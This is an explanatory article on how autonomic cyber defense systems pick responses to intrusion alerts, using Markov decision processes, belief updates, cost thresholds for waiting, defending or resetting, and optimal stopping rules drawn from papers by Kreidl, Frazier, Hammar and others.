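# Autonomic cyber defense: how automated systems choose a response to a detected intrusion

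## The decision after an alert, and the models used to describe it

An autonomic defense system is software that senses, decides and acts to protect a computer or network without waiting for a person. Most of its evidence comes from an intrusion detection system (IDS), which raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. The defense system then chooses a response, such as killing a process, cutting a machine off from the network, resetting it, or continuing to watch for now. Since the early 2000s, researchers have described this choice with two models from control theory and operations research, the Markov decision process and its partially observable variant. Response has been studied far less than detection. In *Optimal countermeasures selection against cyber attacks*, a survey of research from 2012 to 2016, Nespoli, Papamartzivanos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the complexity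 of automated response and the difficulty of adapting it to changing environments.

Suppose an alert suggests that a public web server is under attack. The cause may be a worm, a program that breaks into one machine and then uses it to break into others. It may also be a burst of ordinary visitors. Kreidl and Frazier (2004), in *Feedback Control Applied to Survivability*, gave their defense system three responses for this situation. It can wait for another reading, kill the process that looks suspicious, or reset the server, which in their design means halting it and calling on an administrator to repair it. (In their experiments the reset only posted a message on the terminal.)

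Waiting does no harm if the alert is false, but if it is true, the worm goes on from scanning for a weakness to breaking in, downloading its payload and installing it, all within tens of seconds in Kreidl and Frazier's example. The server then starts attacking other machines. Killing the right process can stop the worm at any point before it spreads, but killing the wrong one interrupts legitimate work. A reset still helps when killing processes no longer does, but it makes the service unavailable to everyone. Kreidl and Frazier call the harm done by attacks the failure cost and the disruption caused by the defense itself the maintenance cost. The system has to balance the two many times an hour, on poor evidence.

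### Why a fixed table does badly

The obvious way to automate the choice is with a table that assigns a response to each alert. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, describes such static rules as the traditional approach, along with incident-response playbooks, which are procedures that experts configure in advance.

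A lookup table is sometimes the right way to choose a response. *SARA* (Lewandowski, Van Hook and colleagues, 2001), a design from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, gives the example of a wrapper, a piece of software that sits between an application and the operating system and refuses any request to open files in forbidden directories. The wrapper has nothing to estimate, because the request itself is the offence.

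An alert from an intrusion detection system (IDS) does not prove that an intrusion has occurred. On Hammar's testbed, which runs real software in a virtual copy of a company network, the IDS raised many false alerts. Alert counts during attacks differed clearly from those in normal operation, so they carried information, but they also rose and fell with the number of clients using the services. A rule that works when few clients are active may therefore trigger constantly when many are. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. In Kreidl and Frazier's laboratory trial, a controller that treated every alert as a real attack acted against legitimate processes three times in three minutes of normal operation.

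A wrong response can also cause damage well beyond the machine that triggered it. Lewandowski and colleagues describe a responder that blocks all traffic to and from its own host. That may be sensible for an office computer, but if the host is the network's DNS server, which translates names into addresses, every other machine can no longer find the resources it needs. Preset responses are also predictable. An attacker who knows them can work around them, or trigger them on purpose with a harmless action that looks malicious, causing the defense to shut out legitimate users.

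One response can also affect the next decision. Kreidl and Frazier point out that an early response may suppress or distort later sensor reports. Once the system has killed a suspicious process, the process monitor has nothing more to report about it. The lack of reports could mean that the attack is over or that the worm is running under another name. A table that uses only one alert at a time to choose a response can't account for the system's earlier actions.

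Designers can add rows to the table to cover more conditions, such as "if this alert arrives, the last response was a kill and the load is high, then wait." Lewandowski and colleagues had seen prototypes that listed every combination of system state and attacker action, and judged the result a brittle hierarchy of if-then-else statements that even a slight change to the protected system would break. People also have to write all those rows, which Hammar calls inefficient and prone to error. The alternative is to model how attacks progress, how reliable the sensors are and how bad each outcome would be, and to compute responses from the model.

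### The control loop, and the word "autonomic"

A system that works this way runs in a loop with four parts. Sensors report on the protected machine. A state estimator combines the newest report with its previous estimate and the last response to estimate how far an attack has got. A response selector uses that estimate to pick a response. Actuators carry out the response, and the sensors then report again, whether or not the machine has changed. The estimator builds on its previous estimate, so the system does not have to reread the whole log at each step. Designers do the heavy computation in advance, so the running system does little more than update some probabilities and look up an action.

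Kreidl and Frazier separate active responses, which can alter the attack, from passive ones, which alter only how the next sensor reading is produced. Waiting is passive, while killing a process may be both active and passive. They also borrow two tests from control theory that any such loop must pass at least in part. Controllability requires that some response can change the state, and observability requires that the readings differ from one state to another. If no response can stop a worm, or if the sensors give the same output with and without it, a better method of choosing responses will not help.

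A network can run several loops at different speeds. In Lewandowski and colleagues' design, an inner loop on each machine reacts almost immediately to local evidence, while a slower outer loop gathers information from the whole network and coordinates larger responses. The outer loop could spare the DNS server, but with some delay.

The word "autonomic" comes from physiology, where the autonomic nervous system regulates heartbeat, digestion and pupil width without conscious effort. Paul Horn, then IBM's head of research, applied it to computing in a speech in March 2001, and Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, record that he chose a biological term deliberately. That October, IBM set out the program in *autonomic computing*, a manifesto mainly about the growing complexity of computer systems and the shortage of people able to run them. It listed eight properties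 an autonomic system should have, including self-protection. IDSs of the time alerted administrators, and experts then examined the problem and repaired the system. IBM warned, "There won't be enough experts to handle each incident."

Huebscher and McCann credit IBM with the first use of the phrase "autonomic computing", but the word "autonomic" was already in use in computer security. A paper by Lewandowski and colleagues, dated 23 March 2001, came out of the Autonomic Information Assurance program at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The paper explains the name with the same comparison to the nervous system.

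Kephart and Chess, both IBM researchers, described a similar loop for autonomic computing, with four stages (monitor, analyze, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. These stages closely match the sensors, estimator, selector and actuators. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Software would first collect information, then suggest actions, and later make lower-level decisions itself as people came to trust it.

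### The Markov decision process

The simpler model, a Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the defender can see exactly how far the attack has progressed. It describes decisions made repeatedly over a series of time steps, and it has these parts:

The state, s, holds the facts the model treats as sufficient for predicting what comes next. For the worm, Kreidl and Frazier use six conditions: no attack, scanning, breaking in, downloading, installing, and attacking others. Combining these with three levels of server load gives eighteen states.

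The action, a, is the response: wait, kill or reset. After each action, the system moves to a next state, s′, with transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the probability of s′ given s and a. If the defender waits, the worm either stays at its current step or moves to the next one. If the defender kills a process, the system may also return to "no attack".

Each step has a cost, c(s, a), that depends on the state s and the action a. Leaving an installed worm alone has a high cost, and so does killing a process on a healthy server. Kreidl and Frazier let the cost also depend on the next state. Hammar maximizes rewards instead of minimizing costs, which is equivalent once the sign is reversed. Multiplying every cost by ten doesn't change the best choices, because only the proportions between costs matter.

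A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. To compare two policies one needs a single number for each, and the literature uses two kinds. The first is the expected discounted cost:

J(π) = E[ c(s₁, a₁) + γ c(s₂, a₂) + γ² c(s₃, a₃) + … ]

Here E stands for the average over everything that chance may do, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. With steps of one second and γ = 0.99, a cost a minute and a half away weighs about 40 percent of the same cost now. Hammar uses this form. Kreidl and Frazier use the average cost per step over a very long run:

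J(π) = lim (1/T) · E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ], for t from 1 to T, as T grows without limit

The average suits a server that runs for years, where an outage next month is as bad as one today. Discounting suits cases where the near future matters most, and it usually makes the mathematics easier.

Neither number can come from looking at one step at a time, because a response that is cheap now may lead to an expensive state. The standard way to handle this is an equation by the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let V(s) be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state s onward. Then

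V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], with the sum over all next states s′

The first term in the brackets is the immediate loss from the response, and the second is the expected loss from the states it may lead to. Killing a process is better than waiting if it lowers the second term by more than it raises the first. A computer can solve the equation by starting with a rough guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

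The equation works because P and c depend on the present state and not on how the system reached it, which is called the Markov property. Hammar explains that when a model with this property has finitely many states and actions, fixed probabilities, bounded rewards and γ below 1, it always has a best policy that depends only on the current state, stays the same over time and involves no random choices.

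Computing it is comparatively easy in that the work grows as a polynomial in the number of states and actions, but the number of states can be very large. Ten machines with six possible conditions each have about 60 million combined states.

### The partially observable version, and belief

Real defenders have to infer the state from alerts. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the MDP a list of possible readings, o, and an observation model, O(o | s, a), which gives the probability of each reading when the state is s and the last response was a. Kreidl and Frazier's server has three streams of sensor data, on processes, network traffic and the core of the operating system. Each is either quiet or alerting at each step, so there are eight possible readings. In Hammar's basic definition the reading depends only on the state, but Kreidl and Frazier let it depend on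 the last response too, so the model can include a response that blinds a sensor.

The estimator's output is a belief, b: a probability for every possible state, given all the readings and actions so far. After each action and reading it changes by this formula:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Z

- b(s) is the old probability of state s, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′.
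- a is the response just taken, and o is the reading that followed it.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability from the MDP. The sum runs over all old states s, and it gives the probability of s′ as it stood before the new reading came in.
- O(o | s′, a) is the probability of getting the reading o if the state is now s′.
- Z is the sum of the whole expression in front of the division sign over all possible s′. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

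The estimator first projects the old belief forward in time, then gives more weight to the states that make the new reading likely. The second step applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

In an example with invented numbers, a server is either safe or under attack. An attack begins in any given second with probability 0.001 and continues until the defender stops it. The IDS raises an alert in 60 percent of seconds under attack and in 5 percent of safe ones. The defender starts certain that the server is safe, and waits.

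| What happens | Belief that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| Start | 0% |
| First alert | 1.2% |
| Second alert in a row | 14% |
| Third alert in a row | 65% |
| Then a fourth alert | 96% |
| Or, after the third, a quiet second | 44% |

The detector in this example is twelve times as likely to fire during an attack as when the system is safe. Even so, a table that kills a process at the first alert would be wrong about 83 times out of 84, because attacks are so rare in any given second that false alarms far outnumber true ones. Three alerts in a row are much stronger evidence of an attack.

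The same calculation also accounts for responses. Suppose that after the third alert the system kills the suspect process, and that such a kill ends a real attack 70 percent of the time. The belief then falls from 65 percent to about 20 percent before any new reading arrives, and the next alert updates the belief from that lower starting point.

A policy for a POMDP gives an action for every belief. The defender can discard the raw history because the belief contains everything in the past readings and actions that bears on the present state. In a threshold policy, an especially simple kind, the defender waits until the believed probability of an attack passes a set level and then responds.

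Updating a belief over six states takes only a few dozen multiplications. Finding the best policy is much harder, because the possible beliefs form a continuum, whereas the MDP had a finite list of states. Hammar cites a proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which in practice means that computing time can increase very rapidly as the model grows. Kreidl and Frazier write that an exact solution is typically impossible, and they treat the theory as a guide to good approximations.

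### Eight assumptions

A policy computed in this way is the best one for the model, but how well it works on a real server depends on how closely the model matches that server. Kreidl and Frazier explicitly state three of the eight conditions for that match, namely fixed probabilities, independent readings and negligible delays. The other five are implicit in the definitions or in how people use them.

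1. The list of states is complete enough, so that everything needed to predict the attack and its costs appears in it. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password, and never scans or installs anything, would break this in the worm model.

2. The next state depends only on the present state and the response. A worm that sleeps for exactly an hour after installing itself would break this, since its next move depends on how long it has already been there.

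3. The probabilities are stationary, meaning that they do not change over time. A software update, a new attack tool or a holiday rush of visitors would break this.

4. The defender knows the probabilities. A lack of records from real attacks would break this, and Kreidl and Frazier had to enter a "best guess" for the chance that an attack begins.

5. Successive readings are independent once the state is given, so that each alert counts as fresh evidence. A single faulty backup job that sets off the same false alarm ten times in a row would break this.

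6. Actions take effect at once, and readings arrive without delay. A reset that takes several minutes, while the model moves on to a new decision every second, would break this.

7. All harms fit on one cost scale. A hospital that cannot say how many minutes of downtime equal one stolen patient record would break this.

8. The attacker does not adapt to the defense. An attacker who works out how many alerts trigger a response, and slows down to stay just below that number, would break this.

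## Mathematical analysis when the attack is visible: when a response is worth its cost

The effect of such assumptions is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand. Kreidl (2025) analyzed one with three states and three actions in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*. For most of the paper, Kreidl, who had earlier built the web-server defense with Frazier, assumes the defender has perfect detectors. No real system has them, but with this assumption the defender always knows whether an attack is under way and only has to decide whether a response is worthwhile.

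### Three states and eight numbers

At each time step, the system is normal, under attack, or failed, meaning the attack has succeeded. The defender sees the state and then waits, defends, or resets. Defending means taking a targeted measure, such as killing a process the intrusion needs, while resetting means fully restoring the system, for example by switching to a clean server.

Four probabilities describe what can happen in one stage:

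- pA is the probability that a normal system comes under attack.
- pF is the probability that an attack under way succeeds, if no response stops it.
- pD is the probability that a defense stops the attack.
- pR is the probability that a reset restores a failed system.

An attack never stops by itself, and a failed system stays failed until a reset works. A reset always works during an attack if the system has not yet failed.

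The model also assigns a cost of cA to each stage under attack, cF to each stage of failure, cD to each use of the defense, and cR to each reset. Kreidl requires that an attack in progress cost less than a failure, that defending cost less than resetting, and that a reset cost no more than one stage of failure.

Kreidl shows that the natural policy for costs in that order is not always the best. That policy is to wait when the system is normal, defend when it is under attack and reset when it has failed.

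### From 27 policies to three

Three actions in each of three states make 27 policies. Only a reset can end a failure, so every sensible policy resets a failed system, which leaves nine. Defending a normal system costs money and prevents nothing in this model, so six remain. Three of those reset a normal system at every stage. This prevents all attacks but costs cR per stage, and it is always cheaper to wait and reset at the first sign of an attack.

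The three remaining policies all wait when the system is normal and reset when it has failed. They differ only under attack, when one waits, one defends and one resets.

To compare them, consider one round, in which the system runs normally, comes under attack and eventually returns to normal. The average cost per stage is the expected cost of a round divided by its expected length. Let K be the expected cost of getting out of a failure, counting repeated resets:

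K = [cR + (1 − pR) · cF] ÷ pR

Let q be the probability that a defended attack ends in a given stage, either way, and h the share of defended attacks that succeed:

q = pD + (1 − pD) · pF, and h = (1 − pD) · pF ÷ q

Kreidl's three formulas are then equivalent to these:

- Wait under attack: [cA/pF + K] ÷ [1/pA + 1/pF + 1/pR]
- Defend under attack: [(cD + (1 − pD) · cA)/q + h · K] ÷ [1/pA + 1/q + h/pR]
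- Reset under attack: cR ÷ [1/pA + 1]

The last formula contains neither cF nor pR, because a defender who resets at the first sign of an attack never sees a failure.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A reset always works and costs 1, and every other cost is expressed as a fraction of that. An attack begins with probability 0.1 per stage and succeeds with probability 0.2. The defense works half the time, and each stage under attack costs 0.02.

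| Policy under attack | Length of a round (stages) | Cost of a round | Cost per stage | Stages between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 16 | 1.10 | 0.0688 | 16 |
| Defend, at 0.3 per use | 11.8 | 0.68 | 0.0577 | 71 |
| Defend, at 0.4 per use | 11.8 | 0.85 | 0.0718 | 71 |
| Reset | 11 | 1.00 | 0.0909 | no failures |

The defense is the best choice at a cost of 0.3 per use, but at 0.4 it is worse than doing nothing until the attack succeeds and then resetting. The ranking of these two strategies changes at a cost of about 0.378.

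Kreidl's text assigns the cost cA to every stage that begins under attack, but the defense formula omits it from any stage in which the defense succeeds. Kreidl's model diagram also omits it there and for a reset under attack. One can read this as a convention that a successful response prevents that stage's harm. Including the cost raises the two defense figures to 0.0592 and 0.0732 and the early reset to 0.0927, and moves the switch to about 0.368, but doesn't change the ranking.

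### Why defending can lose

In the row for a defense at 0.4, the defender loses less per stage by waiting, even though an attack causes an average loss of 1.10 if it runs its course and 0.85 if the defender fights it. Waiting reduces the frequency of attacks from one every 11.8 stages to one every 16, because no other attack can begin while one is in progress. A successful defense quickly returns the system to normal, where it can be attacked again.

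That advantage is real if a single persistent intruder comes back each time the defender removes him, because leaving him alone for a while postpones his next attack. But a public web server faces many unrelated attackers, and one intruder's presence doesn't keep the others away. In that case the cost per attack is the better measure, and by that measure defending is better than waiting as long as each use of the defense costs less than 0.55. Kreidl notes that a model with several types of attack needs extra states if the attacks can overlap.

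The comparison between waiting and resetting early depends on the same effect. When resets always work, a defender who waits pays for a reset in the end anyway, plus the cost of the attack up to then. Waiting can only win by spacing the resets further apart. It does so when

cA < pA · cR ÷ (1 + pA)

The right-hand side is the average cost per stage of resetting early, which is 0.0909 in the example. Each extra stage of waiting costs only 0.02, so waiting is the better policy. Kreidl calls it "arguably surprising" that pF drops out of this comparison. The choice between the two policies is therefore the same for a worm that succeeds almost at once and an intruder who takes weeks.

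If an attack begins once in a thousand stages instead of once in ten, the right-hand side falls to about 0.001 and waiting can no longer be better than an early reset. The defender then chooses between defending and resetting early, and defending is better up to a cost of about 0.49. A defense that costs 0.4 is therefore the right choice when attacks are this rare, although it was the wrong one when they were frequent.

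With the original numbers, even a defense that always works on the first attempt is better than waiting only if its cost is less than about 0.76 times that of a reset.

All of these comparisons leave out any harm done at the moment an attack succeeds. Because the reset always works, the defender restores the system in the next stage and never incurs cF. A breach therefore costs exactly as much as a precautionary reset, which is hard to accept if the intruder has copied a customer database. Suppose each successful attack also causes a one-time loss of 0.1, a tenth of the cost of a reset. Waiting then costs 0.0750 per stage and defending at 0.4 costs 0.0732. Defending can still be a mistake in principle, but in this example a small loss per breach is enough to make it the better choice.

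### Why mean time to failure misleads

Engineers often rate a system's dependability by its mean time to failure. In the example, the early reset ranks first on this measure because it allows no failures. Defending comes second, with 71 stages between failures, and waiting comes last, with 16. If the defense costs 0.4, ranking the three by cost gives the reverse order.

The measure is misleading because it leaves out the costs of the defender's responses. A defender who resets early has a perfect failure record but takes the server offline once every 11 stages, compared with once every 16 for a defender who waits, so users lose service more often. Kreidl points out that mean time to repair has a similar flaw, since it also omits response costs.

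### When the reset may not work

Malware that has finished installing itself may survive a reset, for instance by infecting the backup. Kreidl models this by letting pR, the probability that a reset removes such malware, fall below 1. If pR is low enough, resetting early is the best policy whatever the costs.

The reason is simple to see for waiting. A defender who resets early pays for one reset per attack. A defender who waits for the failure needs 1/pR resets on average, so with a reset that works one time in four, each failure takes four. At some point the late resets alone cost more per stage than the early ones, even if attacks and failures do no harm. That happens when

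pR < pF ÷ (pF + pA)

which is 67 percent in the example. Below that level, waiting under attack is never best. Defending drops out as well when

pR < pF · (1 − pD) ÷ [pF · (1 − pD) + pA + pD]

which is 14 percent in the example. This threshold is much lower because the defense stops most attacks before the system needs a reset at all.

Kreidl calls these bounds conservative and later tightens them. They omit the requirement that a stage of failure cost at least as much as a reset, and a defender whose late reset fails incurs the cost of another stage of failure. Accounting for this raises the thresholds to 81 percent for waiting and 26 percent for defending. All the thresholds rise when attacks are rare and fast, so a defender then needs a more reliable reset to justify waiting for a failure.

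Reset reliability also matters when failures are extremely expensive. If pR is below 1 and the cost of failure grows without limit, resetting early is the best policy, because it is the only one under which the system never fails. Suppose that the defense costs nothing, resets after a failure work 90 percent of the time, and the other numbers stay as before. The defense still lets one attack in six succeed, so resetting early is cheaper once a stage of failure costs more than about 47 resets.

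These thresholds rely on the assumption that a reset during an attack always works. That is plausible for a worm still scanning for a weakness, but less so for an intruder who has a foothold in the backup system and has not yet reached his goal. If early resets can also fail, they lose some of their advantage, and the thresholds no longer apply as they stand.

### Recovery by schedule or by evidence

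Kreidl calls a reset at the first sign of attack proactive recovery, and a reset after a failure reactive recovery. In much of the literature, however, "proactive" means restoring machines at regular intervals, whether or not anything looks wrong. Such a schedule makes sense as protection against intrusions that nobody notices. With perfect detectors it would be a waste, since the defender could wait for an actual attack.

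The idea is common in systems that run several copies of a service, called replicas, so that the healthy ones can outvote the compromised ones. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes an algorithm for such systems that tolerates "Byzantine" faults, in which a machine may behave in any way, including maliciously. With proactive recovery, the system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within a short window. The schedule must therefore restore replicas before an attacker can compromise a third of them. *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery* (Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, 2010) keeps the schedule and adds reactive recovery, which lets healthy replicas restore others that they detect or suspect to be compromised.

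Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, compared recovery on a schedule with recovery prompted by alerts from an intrusion detection system, to measure how much the alerts help. They ran a replicated web service on a testbed and attacked it with ten types of intrusion. Each time step lasted a minute. They counted the service as available while no more replicas were compromised or crashed than the system could tolerate.

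Starting with three replicas and a recovery every 25 steps, the scheduled system took 8.6 steps on average to begin restoring a compromised replica, and the service was available 93 percent of the time. The alert-driven system took 1.4 steps and reached 99 percent availability, but it also recovered replicas more than twice as often, so part of the improvement came from more frequent recoveries. Scheduling a recovery every 15 steps raised the scheduled system's availability to 97 percent. When the schedule was shortened to every five steps, the alert-driven system recovered replicas less often than the scheduled one but still began restoring compromised replicas sooner, so the alerts also improved the timing of recoveries.

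The alert-driven system could also add replicas. Hammar and Stadler tested a third design that added replicas when alerts rose but kept the 25-step schedule, and it reached only 94 percent, so quick recovery accounts for most of the gain. The gain was smaller when the systems started with more replicas. With nine, the 25-step schedule achieved 98 percent and the alert-driven system about 100.

These results support acting early on evidence, even when it includes false alarms. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations in CybORG, an environment for training automated defenders. In those simulations, it was critical to recover compromised machines promptly and to harden the network in advance. Neither study tests Kreidl's thresholds. A test would need to vary how reliably a reset removes an established intruder.

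### Is the model too simple?

Kreidl presented an early version of the 2025 three-state model, *Analysis of a Markov decision process model for intrusion tolerance* (2010), at a workshop in Chicago. That version assumed that every reset worked. Robert Constable of Cornell University, another speaker, questioned this assumption, and Kreidl responded by generalizing the analysis, which led to the reliability thresholds.

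Kreidl then submitted the longer paper to *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, which rejected it. The workshop audience had liked the model's simplicity, but the journal's reviewers found the model overly simplified and thought its implications had little practical relevance. They also disliked that the paper only summarized its extensions, and advised Kreidl to analyze each one thoroughly in a separate submission. Kreidl posted the manuscript online in September 2025, adding only a discussion of strategic attackers, and describes it as "essentially unreviewed".

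The reviewers' criticism about practical use has merit, because the paper contains no measured probabilities or costs, and the examples above show how much the best choice can change when attacks become rarer or a breach causes a small extra loss. In the conclusion, Kreidl concedes much of this, leaves open how far the results apply to systems of realistic size, and calls for tests of prototype controllers under real attacks.

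The objection is weaker against the paper's negative results, which show that a defender with perfect detectors should not always fight an attack in progress and that a free defense is not always worth using. These results contradict general rules that many people would take for granted, and a single consistent counterexample, however simple, is enough to refute such a rule. A more detailed model can still show that the exceptions are rare in practice.

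A more detailed model also needs more transition probabilities, and any that nobody has measured must be guessed. A model with n states and m actions has up to m · n · (n − 1) of them. Kreidl's three-state model would have up to 18, but its structure reduces them to four. Kreidl and Frazier's web-server model, with eighteen states and three responses, would have up to 918, although most are zero because an attack can move from each state to only a few others.

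*Markov Decision Process to Enforce Moving Target Defence Policies* (2019) studies moving target defense, the practice of changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Its model is about as abstract as Kreidl's, with the same three actions but four states: normal, targeted, exploited and breached. The extra state separates an attacker who has only picked a target from one who is already exploiting a weakness. Kreidl's model has a single attack state for both, though the right response may well differ between them.

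### When stages have different lengths

The model so far assumes that every stage takes the same amount of time. In practice, killing a process may take a fraction of a second and a reset several minutes, and records of past attacks usually give rates in clock time, such as one attempt every half hour. Kreidl therefore outlines an extension to a semi-Markov decision process, an MDP in which the time between state changes is random.

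The defender chooses an action in the current state, and the next state is random, with the usual transition probabilities. The time the move takes is also random, and its distribution may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Costs build up at a certain rate for as long as the move lasts.

Variation in how long moves take adds little difficulty if the defender can see the state. The best policy is still a table with one action per state, and calculating it requires only the average duration of each move. For example, the best choice is the same whether a reset always takes 30 seconds or takes anywhere from zero to 60 seconds with an average of 30.

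The averages themselves can change whether a defense is worth its cost. In the worked example, suppose that a stage lasts one second and a reset takes five seconds instead of one, while the outage costs the same per second. Waiting then costs 0.255 per second. A defense at 0.4, which was not worth using when resets took one second, now costs 0.121 per second, less than half as much as waiting.

Caiazzi, Iannucci and colleagues (2026), in *From attack trees to timed stochastic games*, found a similar sensitivity in a computed contest between an attacker and a defender over a web server and a database. The defender won when disabling a vulnerable proxy took one second but lost when it took four, with everything else unchanged. They chose the costs and durations only for illustration, so the result does not predict how a real contest would end, but it does show that a model without durations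 can produce a plan that is too slow to work.

They used fixed durations and a single counter that tracks how far one side's actions are ahead of the other's. They considered semi-Markov models, which can describe random durations, but decided against them because someone would have to specify and check a probability distribution for each duration, and the computation would be harder.

A more basic problem appears when the attack is hidden. The defender then updates a belief about the current state from each new alert, and this update assumes that the present state is enough to predict what comes next. In a semi-Markov model, that assumption holds only at the moment the state changes. At any other time, the prediction also depends on how long the system has been in its current state. A defender who can see the state can note when it last changed, but one who has only alerts does not know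 when the worm moved from breaking in to downloading, or whether it has.

Suppose a download always takes ten seconds. If it began nine seconds ago, it is almost finished, and if it began one second ago, there is still time to stop it. An 80 percent belief that the worm is downloading could apply in either case, because it doesn't include when the download began.

Kreidl gives one exception. If durations follow an exponential distribution, the time already spent in a state says nothing about the time remaining. With a mean of ten seconds, the chance that the download ends within the next second is about 9.5 percent, whether it began one second ago or nine. The ordinary belief update then works again, once the transition probabilities take account of the time τ since the last update. Kreidl treats the process as if a clock ticked at random moments, on average once every d seconds, with one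 possible change of state per tick. If P is the table of transition probabilities for a single tick, the table for the whole interval is

P(τ) = Σ Pᵏ · e^(−τ/d) · (τ/d)ᵏ ÷ k!, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Each term is the effect of exactly k ticks, weighted by the probability that k ticks occur in that time. The exponential durations that make this calculation convenient are unrealistic for many attacks. An exponential duration is more likely to be very short than close to its average, whereas a download of known size over a steady connection takes about the same time on every run.

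*ChronosPerseus* (2022) can handle durations that are not exponentially distributed. Its belief update also uses the time each move took, giving more weight to moves that usually take about that long. But the defender has to observe that time, and an alert shows only when a sensor reacted, which may be well before or after the attacker moved on. If the defender can't observe the time, a designer can assume exponential durations or add states that record how long each step of the attack has lasted. The extra states restore the Markov property, but they enlarge a problem that hidden states already make hard to solve.

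## Mathematical analysis when the attack is hidden: how much evidence should trigger a response

A defender with perfect detectors only has to decide whether a response would do more good than harm, but one who sees only alerts must also decide how sure to be of an attack before acting.

### How belief grows with each alert

Take again the server whose detector raises an alert in 60 percent of steps under attack and in 5 percent of safe ones, but let an attack begin with probability p in each safe step. The belief update is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability of an attack divided by the probability that there is none:

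new odds = likelihood ratio × (old odds + p) ÷ (1 − p)

The likelihood ratio of a reading is its probability under attack divided by its probability when the server is safe. It is 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12 for an alert and 0.4 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.42 for a step with no alert.

Suppose p is 0.01 and the defender starts certain that the server is safe. The first alert raises the odds that the server is compromised to about 0.12, or a belief of 11 percent. A second consecutive alert raises the belief to 61 percent, and a third to 95 percent. In the earlier example, where p was 0.001, three alerts raised it to only 65 percent. A policy that acts above 80 percent therefore responds at the third alert when p is 0.01 but needs a fourth when p is 0.001, even though the detector and the alerts are the same.

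| Start probability per step | Average wait for an attack, if a step is 30 seconds | Belief after 1, 2 and 3 alerts | Alerts in a row needed to pass 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 minutes | 11%, 61%, 95% | 3 |
| 0.001 | 8 hours | 1.2%, 14%, 65% | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 3.5 days | 0.1%, 1.5%, 16% | 5 |
| 0.00001 | 5 weeks | 0.01%, 0.2%, 1.8% | 6 |

Each tenfold drop in the start probability means the defender needs about one more alert before responding, because each alert multiplies the odds by 12. A defender whose estimate is ten times too high will respond about one alert too early. That error is tolerable, but few operators know the true figure even to within a factor of ten. They can estimate the detector's two rates by staging attacks on a copy of the network, as Hammar (2026) describes in *CSLE*, a paper on a platform for such experiments. But this doesn't work for the start probability,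 because the experimenter decides when the attacks begin.

### The base-rate problem

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the rarity of attacks is the main obstacle to useful alerts. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting a positive test without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that writes a million audit records a day. If the site suffers two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, only about one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion.

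If a detector caught every intrusive record and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, about 66 percent of its alerts would be correct. If it caught only 70 percent of intrusive records, 58 percent would be correct. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2 percent would be correct, even if the detector missed nothing. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring such alarms, and doubted that any detector could reduce false alarms to one in 100,000 and still catch most intrusions.

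Axelsson describes the probabilities behind this calculation as subjective and calls for measurements. The argument is also based on single alerts, whereas a belief update combines them. Suppose a detector catches 70 percent of intrusive records and raises one false alarm per thousand benign records. One alert then raises the belief in an intrusion to only 1.4 percent, but a second alert on the same user's next record raises it to 91 percent if the alerts are independent. Waiting for more alerts can therefore make up for a mediocre detector, but it delays the response.

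*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the optimal time to wait after a signal before acting on it, along with a simpler rule that looks only a short way ahead. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than several common rules, including "m-strike" rules, which act once the number of alerts reaches a fixed m.

### Response as optimal stopping

Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory that studies when to act if waiting brings information but also has drawbacks. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) applies it to a company network. The hidden state is 1 if there is an intrusion and 0 otherwise. Every 30 seconds, the defender reads the counts of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, then either continues or takes a defensive action, called a "stop".

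The defender has L stops and must use them in a fixed order. The experiments used up to three: revoking user certificates, blocking addresses that the IDS had flagged, and closing the gateway to all outside traffic. An intrusion begins with probability 0.01 per step and continues until the defender uses the last stop, which ends the episode.

Hammar's thesis gives the reward in a simpler form than the paper, with s standing for the hidden state:

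- continue: R_sla + s · R_int ÷ L
- stop: s · R_st ÷ L

Hammar and Stadler set the reward for keeping the service running (R_sla) to 1, the loss from an intrusion (R_int) to −10, and the reward for stopping an intrusion (R_st) to 50.

With these values and a single stop, the defender earns 1 for continuing when the network is safe and loses 9 for continuing under attack. It earns 50 for stopping under attack and nothing for stopping otherwise. The model has no explicit penalty for a false alarm, but stopping too early ends the episode, so the defender gives up about 100 future steps of service and the chance to earn 50 later.

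Comparing an immediate stop with a stop one step later gives part of the answer. At belief b, the extra step earns 1 − 10b on average. It also raises the chance that the stop will catch an intrusion by 0.01 · (1 − b), which is worth 0.5 · (1 − b). The total is positive whenever b is below 1/7, so waiting is always better than stopping at a belief below about 14 percent.

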